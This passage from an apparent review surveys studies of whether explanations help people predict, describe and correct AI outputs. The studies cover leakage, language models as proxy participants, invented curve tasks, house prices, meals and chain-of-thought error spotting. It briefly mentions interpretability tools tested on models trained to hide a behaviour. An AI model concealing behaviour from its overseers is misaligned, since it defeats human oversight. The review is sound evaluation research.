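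Written explanations can reveal a system's output without stating it outright. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The options were "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion", and the explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A reader can pick the system's answer from this explanation without seeing the question.

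The researchers gave the test to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. They counted an explanation as leaking if the model could predict the output from the explanation alone. By this standard, about 85 per cent of the explanations written by people leaked in one collection and 97 per cent in another. Hase and colleagues wanted to keep leaking from dominating the score, but they don't regard it as a fault in itself, since a good explanation often mentions its conclusion.

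To compute the adjusted score, the researcher first sorts the cases into those with leaking and non-leaking explanations. In each group, she subtracts the accuracy without explanations from the accuracy with them. She then averages the two differences, giving both groups equal weight.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer. Accuracy rises from 60 to 95 per cent on those cases and falls from 60 to 50 per cent on the other 20. The plain gain over all 100 cases is 26 points, but the adjusted gain is (35 − 10) / 2, or 12.5 points. The adjusted gain is lower because it gives more weight to the cases without leaks, where the explanations did harm. It still gives some credit for leaking, because the 35-point rise counts for half the score.

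### Language models in place of people

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, some researchers have language models take the prediction test instead. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined this practice in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They had four language models predict the outputs of programs that sorted texts into classes, such as biographies by occupation or film reviews by sentiment. The programs had classified half the cases correctly and half incorrectly.

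In the condition with the least information, a language model received a description of the task and the names of the classes, but no examples of the program's outputs and no explanations. It had no information about the particular program, yet it scored above 0.7 on several sets of texts. In the formula above, *p* is 0.5 and *R* can't be higher than 1, so a score of 0.7 requires *W* to be at least 0.4. The language model therefore matched at least 40 per cent of the program's errors. If it matched only 90 per cent of the right outputs, it must have matched half of the errors.

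This is probably because different systems find the same cases hard. If a surgeon's biography is mostly about clinics and patients, the program and the language model may both label her a physician. Poché and colleagues suggest that the language models mainly solved the sorting task themselves and relied little on the program. Balancing removes the advantage of knowing the right answers, but a test-taker who happens to make the same mistakes as the program still scores higher.

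On one set of film reviews, the language models' answers almost always matched the true labels. They therefore agreed with the program close to 50 per cent of the time, as we would expect from someone who knows the answers but nothing about the program.

Explanations made little difference to the scores. The most helpful kind listed concepts that the program had learned, and generally added one to three points with three of the four language models. The fourth model did worse with most kinds of explanation. The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little. For a program that sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked dentists to words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another offered only academic words, such as "professor" and "faculty", as evidence against someone being a dentist. The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

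#### Hidden class names

Replacing names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class 0" can stop a test-taker from solving the task directly. Without examples or explanations, a language model can then only guess. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a new way to cheat. They invented an explanation that consists only of the class name, which reveals that "Class 0" means "surgeon" but not how the program decides.

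With the real names visible, this empty explanation improved scores by a negligible 0.2 points. With the names hidden, it improved them by about 14 points and beat every genuine method tested, because it revealed what the labels meant and the language model could again sort the biographies as before. Hiding the names in the explanations too wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a synonym or a list of surgical terms would give the same information.

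### Which lessons apply to people

The arithmetic of a balanced test is the same whoever takes it. People can also share a program's mistakes, for example when they misread an ironic film review, so a person who scores 70 per cent on a balanced test may have learned nothing about the program. The lesson about hidden names should also apply, because anyone who learns that "Class 0" means "surgeon" can use her own knowledge of surgeons.

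The finding that explanations made little difference may not apply to people or to stronger language models. The models tested had their study examples available throughout, whereas some of Hase and Bansal's students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. The models' training data probably included the public collections of texts. The models were also small by current standards, with no more than 15 billion parameters, and they answered without working through the problem first.

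Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared people and language models in a counterfactual test. Both saw a yes-or-no question and an AI system's answer, then predicted the system's answer to an altered question, first without and then with its explanation. Explanations improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger language model and 31 for a weaker one, on average across three AI systems. The 28 human participants, who saw only one of these systems, improved from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, which could be due to chance.

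A researcher who tested only language models would have greatly overestimated the benefit for people. On the questions that participants answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

The study also shows that counterfactual scores depend heavily on how the questions are altered. Before they saw explanations, people predicted 82 per cent of the answers correctly when the alteration only changed a word of quantity, as from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?". They predicted only 36 per cent correctly when it overturned an assumption, for example by giving France a president instead of a king. Studies that use different alterations can therefore report very different levels of understanding for equally well-informed people.

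### Better tests

Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the system's errors, which lets researchers estimate *W*, the share of errors that people foresee, with some precision. A random sample of 20 of Marta's files would contain about two errors, too few to tell a good predictor from a lucky one. But the office would first have to find enough errors to build the test, and it may know only about the obvious ones.

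#### Comparing with no explanation

Every test of an explanation also needs a comparison in which people, or language models, make the same predictions without the explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent example, in which AI agents had to judge whether a change to a prompt would alter a language model's behaviour. In one case, the model misdescribed the output of a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

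Some agents could use one of three tools that interpret a model's internal activity, while others saw only the text of the conversation. Agents with the tools predicted no better than those without them. All three tools had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide a particular behaviour. Without the comparison group, Karvonen and colleagues might have credited the tools with predictions that agents could make just by reading the conversation.

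#### Tasks that nobody knows

Researchers can make prior knowledge useless by inventing the task. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) had people diagnose aliens as healthy or sick from imaginary traits such as glow. Participants knew nothing about alien medicine, so they had to rely on the examples and explanations.

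The researchers also used the alien tasks to check simulations in which simple computer models stood in for users. Of the 17 differences between types of explanation that the simulations produced, seven also appeared among the 156 people analysed, and 13 appeared among the better-scoring half of each group. The result for the better scorers is weaker evidence than it looks, because selecting them after the test narrows the spread of scores and makes differences easier to detect.

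Another option is to use a real task that people do badly. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used the detection of fake hotel reviews, a task on which people are right about 60 per cent of the time and the two programs tested were right almost 90 per cent of the time. The 173 participants correctly predicted between 53 and 61 per cent of the outputs, depending on their group, and none of the explanations clearly helped. If people's errors are unrelated to the program's, someone who predicts the output by judging the reviews herself will match the program about 58 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). The participants may therefore have learned nothing that helped them predict.

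Arora and colleagues also asked participants to edit reviews so that the program would change its label. People who had trained with a list of the words most closely tied to each label succeeded with 32 per cent of the test reviews, even though they could no longer see the list, compared with 12 per cent for people who had seen no explanations. A person can know a few things that affect a program's output without knowing how the program will combine everything in a new case, and a prediction test can miss this partial knowledge.

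A score above chance is better evidence that people have learned something about the system when the task is unfamiliar. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) relies on this reasoning. However, people who predict well can't always state the rule they have learned, and the paper cautions that prediction scores don't necessarily carry over to decisions made with an AI. Invented tasks also exclude the expertise that overseers bring to their work. Marta's knowledge of the benefit rules would inflate her score on a prediction test, but she needs it to recognise a wrong recommendation.

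#### Allowing for difficult cases

If two people take tests with different cases, one may score higher only because her cases were easier. Researchers can adjust for this with item response theory, which estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest version,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of getting it right. Suppose Marta gets 75 per cent right on cases of difficulty 1, and her colleague gets 75 per cent right on cases of difficulty −1. Marta's estimated ability is 2.1 and her colleague's is 0.1. If they swapped tests, the formula predicts that Marta would get about 96 per cent right and her colleague about 29 per cent.

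*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a program that predicted incomes. Participants first predicted the program's outputs by intuition. They then learned about it by either reading a report or choosing questions in a chat window, and finally predicted its outputs for the same cases again. The two groups had similar intuition scores, but the group that chose questions did better in the final test (p = 0.004). The groups' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly.

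The researchers recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded some people for giving "Work Life Balance" as a reason for a final prediction. This was a random fact added to each case, which the explanations always ranked as least important, so the researchers took citing it as a sign of inattention. But some of these people may have paid attention and misunderstood the explanations, in which case the study left out people for whom the explanations had not worked.

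Adjusting for difficulty also doesn't solve the problem of prior knowledge. If most people expect a program to be right, the cases it gets wrong will be rated the most difficult. But when everyone answers the same questions, this version of the formula gives the same ability estimate to any two people with the same number of correct answers, even if one foresaw eight of the program's errors and the other foresaw none.

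## Predicting a system but misdescribing its rule: an experiment with curves

A good score on a prediction test doesn't show what a person has learned about the system. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify artificial curves, then described the pattern they thought it used. Some of the people with the best prediction scores described the wrong pattern.

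### Curves without a meaning

Each curve was a line of 200 points on unlabeled axes. The researchers started with a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance, and added a bump 30 points wide. Curves with an upward bump (a peak) belonged to Class A, and curves with a downward bump (a valley) belonged to Class B. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys about as large as the added bump, so the bump didn't stand out.

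Participants also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marked the stretch of the curve behind the AI's decision. The position of the bump had nothing to do with the class, so participants had to examine the highlighted stretch and work out for themselves that a peak meant Class A. They couldn't rely on prior knowledge, since people have no expectations about how meaningless curves should be sorted.

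The researchers simulated the AI by fixing each curve's class when they generated it and presenting that class as the AI's decision, so they knew the true rule and could control exactly how correct each heatmap was. A fully correct heatmap highlighted the bump itself, with some noise added for realism. To make less correct ones, the researchers slid the highlight sideways until only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it covered the bump. Each participant saw heatmaps of only one kind. Because the simulated AI never made a mistake, the experiment can't show whether people would foresee a system's errors.

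Participants practised on 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each prediction. They then predicted the classes of 20 more curves without feedback. Half the curves belonged to each class, so someone who guessed would get about 50 per cent right.

### An average between two groups

| Heatmap correctness | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
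| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

(The standard deviation measures how widely the scores in a group spread around their average.)

People whose heatmaps were 70 or 55 per cent correct predicted significantly worse than people whose heatmaps were fully correct. Predictions were also significantly worse with 70 per cent correct heatmaps than with 85 per cent. The difference between 100 and 85 per cent was not significant (p = 0.059), even in a one-sided test, which checks only for a loss, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. Prediction accuracy barely changed between 70 and 55 per cent, and the researchers could rule out a loss of 10 points, or two more errors in 20 predictions.

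The researchers took this as a sign that heatmaps stop helping below some threshold between 100 and 70 per cent, but a steady decline fits the data about as well. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in the first two steps, 6.6 and 8.1 points. By then it was only 4.4 points above chance and had little further to fall.

The average of 69 per cent for the fully correct heatmaps is also misleading because it hides how unevenly people learned from them. Fewer than half the group learned a lot, and many of the others learned almost nothing. Scores formed two clusters, one high and one near chance. Of the 51 people, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, which someone guessing would do only about six times in 1,000. If the other 28 were all guessing, the 23 must have averaged about 92 per cent.

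Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people in the high cluster. None of the 98 people whose heatmaps were 70 or 55 per cent correct scored above 75 per cent. Their scores were only slightly more spread out than if they had tossed a coin for every answer, which would give a standard deviation of 11.2 points. Every group had heatmaps, so the results don't show whether the poor ones were merely useless or drew attention away from the bump.

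### Naming the pattern

After the test, participants wrote down the pattern they thought the AI used. Two researchers independently sorted the answers. They counted an answer as right if it mentioned local peaks or valleys, and as wrong if it named something else, such as the curve's overall trend or the position of the highlight. They used a third category for answers that gave no pattern or described only the heatmap, such as that the AI "focused on the hot areas". They agreed on 173 of the 200 answers and settled the others by discussion.

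37 people named the right pattern, 126 named a wrong one, and 37 named none. Even among the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, only 14 named the right pattern. The next table compares that group's descriptions with their predictions.

| Description | At least 16 of 20 predictions right | Fewer than 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| Right pattern | 12 | 2 |
| Wrong pattern | 9 | 22 |
| No pattern | 2 | 4 |

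People who could name the pattern could usually predict from it. But of the 23 people who predicted accurately, nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. A test based on descriptions would therefore fail 11 people who would pass a test based on predictions.

With 85 per cent correct heatmaps, people more often named the right pattern but predicted poorly than the reverse. Of the 17 people who named the right pattern, only eight predicted at least 16 curves correctly. Some of the other nine may have received credit for a passing mention of "peaks". Others may have known what to look for but been misled by a highlight partly in the wrong place.

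The nine participants who predicted accurately but described the rule wrongly must have been responding to something close to the real pattern. The researchers had generated each curve's overall trend, variability and highlight position independently of its class, so these features contained almost no information about the class, and anyone who relied on them would have been guessing. The nine may have been unable to put the real pattern into words, or they may have learned a similar rule that happened to work on these curves, such as choosing Class A whenever the line rose at the start of the highlighted stretch.

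### When ratings tracked predictions

Participants also rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. In the group shown fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 37 per cent in the group shown the least correct heatmaps, although that second group's predictions were barely better than guesses.

In the group with fully correct heatmaps, the five ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. The researchers suggest that ratings may be informative only when explanations are fully correct. A simpler reason for the lack of a relation in the two groups with the worst heatmaps is that most of the differences in accuracy within those groups were due to luck, which no rating can predict. The group with 85 per cent correct heatmaps supports the researchers'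 suggestion better, because accuracy within it varied much more than luck would explain and most ratings were still unrelated to it.

The researchers also split the group with fully correct heatmaps by prediction accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.33 among the 23 accurate predictors and from −0.15 to 0.10 among the other 28. With so few people, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero, so the difference between the two groups is only suggestive. If a larger study confirmed it, ratings would be least informative about people who don't understand the system, who are the people an office most needs to identify.

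### Better descriptions without better predictions

Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, found a different kind of mismatch when they compared two versions of a display that explained a game-playing AI's moves. The game was noughts and crosses with 36 squares and four in a row needed to win. Before each move, the AI estimated its percentage chances of winning and losing if it took each square. It scored each square by subtracting the chance of losing from the chance of winning, and it usually chose a square with a high score.

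The participants were 69 people with no background in AI, most of them students. Thirty-four used the original display, which had three charts of the scores. The other 35 used a redesigned version that added exact percentages and a list of the five best squares at the AI's previous move. In two-hour sessions, participants watched three games and predicted 17 of the AI's moves. They also gave reasons for their predictions, pointed out flaws in the AI's play and commented on what had happened in each game.

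#### Scoring the descriptions

The researchers turned the written comments into a concept score, using weights based on advice from the person who built the AI. For example, a comment that the AI ignored its opponent's moves earned 15 points, while a comment that it was learning lost 15. The group with the redesigned display averaged 129 points and the other group 109.

The evidence for this improvement is weak. The p-value was 0.049 in a one-sided test, which Hamid and colleagues chose because earlier studies of their redesign method had found only benefits. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.10. Repeating a point also raised a person's score. Someone who made each of the six correct points once would score only 52, so the averages reflect how often people repeated points as well as how many they knew.

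#### Scoring the predictions

For predictions, the researchers measured how far each one was from the AI's choice:

prediction error = | score of the square the AI chose − score of the square the person predicted |

The vertical bars mean that the sign is ignored. Suppose the AI chooses a square with a score of 60. Someone who predicted a square with a score of 55 has an error of 5, and someone who predicted one with a score of −20 has an error of 80. Right-or-wrong scoring would treat the two predictions as equally bad.

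The formula is based on a measure from Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*. They asked 86 people to predict four moves in the same kind of game. Only 10, 3 and 3 people chose the exact square for the first three moves, while 80 did for the fourth. Explanations are hard to compare when nearly everyone gets the same score on a question. When the researchers instead graded each prediction by how highly the AI ranked the chosen square, most people did well on the second and third moves.

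Partial credit can reveal differences that right-or-wrong scoring misses. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues reanalysed the 17 predictions from the display experiment. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a visible difference between the two groups on only one move, while the error formula showed a difference on six moves. However, prior knowledge can also keep the error small, because someone good at noughts and crosses will often pick a square that a competent AI rates highly.

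People with the redesigned display did not predict better than the others, and their errors tended to be larger, though not significantly. The ninth move of the first game shows how the new list could mislead them. The AI chose square F3, which 20 of the 34 people with the original display had predicted, but only 8 of the 35 with the redesigned one. The list showed the best squares at the AI's previous move, and F3 wasn't among them because the opponent's reply had changed the game. On some other moves, when the game had changed less, the list helped.

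Hamid and colleagues suggest that the redesign taught people facts about the AI but not the skill of applying them, which takes practice. Alternatively, some of those facts may have been too simple. The researchers write that predicting F3 required thinking about how to block the opponent, yet the comment that the AI ignored its opponent earned the most points. Anyone who believed that comment would have had a reason to predict a different square.

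The comparison is also between groups, so it doesn't show that the individuals who gave the best descriptions predicted badly. In the experiment with curves, the same people who could predict the system misdescribed its rule.

### Several abilities called understanding

If understanding is a single quality, at least one of these measures must be faulty. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, argue instead for describing it as a set of abilities. They list six:

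- recognising what an output means
- assessing whether it is adequate
- predicting what the system will do
- intervening to get a desired result
- explaining how the system works
- designing such a system

They use "intervening" to mean changing the input or the system itself, as when a job applicant rewrites her application to suit a hiring program. This is different from overriding a decision.

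On this account, a person can predict a system without being able to explain it. Speith and colleagues point out that someone can learn to predict a system by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing what causes what. Explaining, unlike intervening, requires putting knowledge into words.

The right test then depends on the job. Hamid and colleagues give the example of someone buying a self-driving car, who may need to predict whether it will brake for a pedestrian but not which route it will take. Marta sees the benefit program's recommendation before she acts, so she doesn't have to predict it. She most needs to be able to assess it, because she has to recognise when a recommendation is wrong. Speith and colleagues note that people can do this without being able to predict what the system will do. Predictions and descriptions are both indirect evidence of whether Marta can do her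 job.

#### Why predictions may be the better evidence

People often know more than they can express. Native English speakers say "a big red bus" rather than "a red big bus", but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. An abstract curve is also hard to describe in a sentence or two, and someone else must judge whether the description is right. The design of the curves implies that the nine people who predicted accurately but gave wrong descriptions had learned something useful that their answers didn't convey.

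Another problem is that people quickly forget or misremember how they reached a conclusion, as Block and Ragan (2020) warn in *Micro-entries*, a review of ways to study mental models. They recommend asking for short written explanations throughout a session. The participants who classified curves described the AI's pattern only once, after 40 predictions.

#### Why a wrong description still matters

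A person can correctly predict every case in a test and still have the wrong rule, if the test contains no case where their rule and the system's rule give different results. Suppose the legal limit for Marta's benefit is an average income of €2,000 a month. Marta thinks the program refuses anyone whose average is above the limit, but it actually refuses anyone who earned more than €2,000 in any single month. The table shows four test cases and one new applicant.

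| Applicant | Income in three months | Marta's rule | The program's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | €1,400, €1,400, €1,400 | Approve | Approve |
| Test 2 | €2,300, €2,300, €2,300 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Test 3 | €1,800, €1,900, €1,700 | Approve | Approve |
| Test 4 | €2,600, €2,500, €2,400 | Refuse | Refuse |
| New | €500, €3,500, €500 | Approve | Refuse |

Marta gets all four test cases right. She would also get 100 out of 100 if every applicant had a steady income, so a longer test of the same kind wouldn't expose her mistake. The new applicant's average is €1,500, but the program refuses him because of one good month. If Marta works out the average herself, she will catch the error. If she is short of time, she may assume that anyone the program refuses must be over the limit, and sign off. If she had understood the real rule, she would have known to check every refused applicant with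 an uneven income.

The same problem could affect the people who predicted curves well. Their test curves came from the same process as their practice curves, so a rule that was only nearly right could have worked throughout. Someone who chose Class A whenever the line rose at the start of the highlighted stretch might do badly if the researchers changed the shape of the bump.

#### Using a description to choose the next test case

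Block and Ragan recommend combining predictions with confidence ratings and written reasons, because a correct prediction alone may not show whether a person knows why the system will behave that way. A written reason can also help a researcher design a better prediction test. If Marta writes that the program "goes by the average", the researcher can test her rule by asking her to predict the result for an applicant with a low average and one high month. This test doesn't depend on how well she expresses herself.

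The existing data may be enough to check whether some participants knew more than they wrote. Suppose one of the nine wrote that Class A curves have a rising trend. Some test curves probably had a rising trend and a valley, or a falling trend and a peak. If she classified these by the bump, she knew more than she wrote. The researchers have published their data and the code that generated the curves, so others could run this check. Testing a written rule closer to the real one, such as whether the line rises at the start of the highlighted stretch, would require new curves with bumps of a different shape.

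## Do prediction scores and ratings foretell good decisions? Studies of meals and house prices

A prediction test is a proxy task, a convenient substitute for the decisions an overseer such as Marta has to make. Researchers usually hope that explanations that help people predict will also help them decide. Experiments published in 2020 and 2021 tested that hope with simulated AI systems and simple formulas, and checked whether trust ratings were a better guide to good decisions. A November 2025 study compares trust ratings with people's ability to spot errors in the written reasoning of newer models.

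### The same meals, two tasks

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of each plate's nutrients, and it was wrong about six of the 24. For half of the plates, the AI's explanation was a set of photographs of four other plates it had classed as similar, and for the other half it was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

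In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They could see each plate's true fat content, so they didn't need to know anything about food. In the second experiment, 102 other people judged the plates themselves without seeing the fat content. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
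|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| People who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Deciding with the AI's help** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
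| People who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

People caught 63 per cent of the AI's errors when they saw similar plates and 48 per cent when they saw ingredients. The difference is statistically significant, but each person met only about three errors with each kind of explanation, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 26 points. The difference did not show up in the prediction scores, and scoring the AI's errors separately would not have revealed it, because people foresaw those errors equally often with both explanations.

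Overall accuracy would have hidden the difference too. Weighting the decision scores by how often the AI was right gives about 74 per cent for people who saw similar plates and 73 per cent for those who saw ingredients. The gap is small because people who saw similar plates also rejected slightly more correct recommendations.

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the similar plates, while people who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient list. A designer who asked users doing the real task which version they trusted would therefore have chosen the ingredient list, with which users missed about half of the errors. The ratings from the prediction task favoured the version that was better for catching errors, but with only two versions, there was an even chance of that happening by luck.

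The prediction scores were also low, averaging 64 per cent. People would have scored 75 per cent, or 18 of the 24 plates, if they had ignored the explanations, read off the true answer and assumed that the AI's answer would match it.

In the decision experiment, people without an AI answered 46 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, no better than chance. Most people clearly couldn't check the AI's answers from their own knowledge of nutrition. The similar plates may have helped because people can see a mismatch between pictures without knowing anything about fat. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a person could spot this by comparing the photographs.

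Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so those results are less likely to be due to chance. But they compared only two explanations on one kind of problem. The explanations also differed slightly between the tasks. Those in the decision task included the AI's recommendation, which was left out of the prediction task because it would have given away the answer.

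### Predicting a price and setting one

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had the same people do both tasks. They ran four experiments with about 3,800 people in total, who estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The simplest version of the model used only two facts about each apartment:

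price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version used these and six more facts, such as the distance to the subway. Some people saw the formula and others saw only the price it produced. The researchers chose the test apartments so that, with one exception, both versions gave the same price after rounding. Any differences between groups on those apartments therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

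The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, the people with a model moved on to twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the selling price themselves.

The researchers invented the last apartment as a trap, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet (67 square metres). The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even when another bathroom makes little sense, so it valued the apartment at about $1.5 million. The invented apartment had no true price, but the researchers were confident that the model's figure was far too high.

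| What people saw | Average error in predicting the model | Average error in own price, ordinary apartments | Average own price for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with two facts | $132,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Two-fact model, formula hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight-fact model, formula hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| Formula with eight facts | $261,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |

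People who saw the short formula were by far the best at predicting the model's prices. On ordinary apartments, this did not make their own prices more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, they stayed closest to the model's mistaken price, averaging about $20,000 below it. The group with the eight-fact model and no formula averaged about $250,000 below it.

People who saw the long formula predicted the model worst, yet they corrected its mistake less than either group without a formula. So we can't conclude that predicting well makes people worse at correcting errors. Seeing a formula seems to have mattered more than skill at predicting. The published comparisons are between groups, so they don't show whether the best predictors within a group corrected the mistake more or less than the others.

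Another apartment in the test, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-fact model valued it at $1.19 million. People who saw a formula priced this apartment less accurately than people who saw only the model's output, and those with no model came closest. On ordinary apartments, the group with no model had done much worse than everyone else, with an average error of $331,000. An evaluation that used only ordinary apartments would have shown that the model helped, but not that it made people less accurate on unusual ones.

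People's confidence in the model was no better a guide to their decisions. In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula were slightly more confident in the model than those who saw eight facts and no formula, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely on ordinary apartments. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and apartment prices cut to a tenth, the difference in confidence did not reappear, although the other main results did.

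#### When the formula did no harm

The harm disappeared in a third experiment, in which people priced all twelve apartments before they learned there was a model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their prices. Those who saw a formula corrected the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment about as much as those who didn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people who had already priced an apartment had probably looked at it properly, whereas in the earlier experiments the numbers in the formula may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. Second, the earlier participants set their own price while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. People tend to stay close to a number in front of them, an effect called anchoring, and those who could predict the model well were looking at a number close to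 its mistaken prediction.

A fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the prediction step. People who saw the formula still priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million, compared with $1.32 million for people who didn't, so anchoring on one's own prediction can't be the whole explanation. Other participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They averaged $1.27 million whether or not they saw the formula. People who saw the formula could evidently correct the mistake once something drew their attention to it.

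### Trust and wrong advice

The first meal study used ratings to compare two explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, also examined whether higher trust was associated with accepting more wrong advice. They analysed data from 199 people who had to make meals healthier by choosing the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choosing a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour.

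A simulated AI made suggestions for both steps. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient. If it overlooked the rice on a plate, for example, it might suggest replacing the carrots.

People who rated their trust in the AI more highly accepted its wrong choice of ingredient significantly more often, but did not accept its correct choices significantly more often. People who trusted the AI more, or said they would like to use it often, also did worse when it made errors.

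Trust had no significant relation with accepting the AI's entire suggestion, meaning both the ingredient to remove and its replacement. One likely reason is that the researchers' overall measure counted people as following the AI only if they accepted both parts. When the AI was wrong and gave an ordinary explanation, people followed its choice of ingredient 64 per cent of the time but accepted the whole suggestion only 30 per cent of the time. Someone who agreed to remove the carrots but picked a different replacement had been misled by the AI, but the researchers counted this as the person's own error in the overall score.

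With 199 people, a correlation of about 0.14 is enough for statistical significance, so a trust rating could still be a poor guide to which individuals are gullible. Each person also used two of several designs, some of which made people think before they accepted advice. If a design lowered both trust and acceptance, it would produce a correlation even if more trusting people were no more gullible than others using the same design.

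The design made a large difference to how often people caught the AI's errors. On the meals the AI got wrong, people with no AI found the main source of carbohydrates 49 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation from the start found it only 8 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 27 per cent when people had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues call such measures cognitive forcing. People caught the most errors with the designs they trusted and liked least, so an office that picked its software by user ratings could end up with software that lets more errors through.

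### Flagging errors in written reasoning

Many newer AI models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice mistakes in this reasoning. Each of 800 people saw one picture and a description of a social situation, then a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or had one error that the researchers had inserted.

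Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
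| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Average trust was lower when the reasoning was flawed, but this depended on people noticing the flaw. Among those who were shown flawed reasoning, people who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, and people who missed it gave 3.12, almost the same as for sound reasoning. An office therefore can't tell from a fairly high rating alone whether the reasoning was good or the person overlooked a flaw.

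Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, perhaps because some readers filled the gap themselves or thought the step too obvious to mention. They were also the most common flaw the researchers found in six models' explanations that had no inserted errors.

Across all participants, trust correlated at 0.82 with agreement and −0.45 with reporting an error. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge a system by whether they like its verdict and don't examine its reasoning. The negative correlation could equally reflect good judgement, since people who find an error ought to trust the system less. The order of the questions fits this reading, because people looked for errors before rating their trust. The researchers acknowledge their results don't show that agreeing with a verdict makes people less attentive.

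The effect of tone is harder to explain as good judgement. The researchers varied the wording of the reasoning, using phrases such as "without doubt" in some versions and "possibly" in others. People reported errors 47 per cent of the time with neutral wording and 41 per cent with confident wording, but average trust was 2.70 with both. An office that monitored only trust ratings would have missed the change. Both percentages seem to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms.

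Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so agreeing with a verdict is not the same as accepting wrong advice. Participants also had no decision to make. They were asked to look for a flaw, and people probably notice fewer flaws in ordinary work, where nobody asks them to look.

### Where the attention goes

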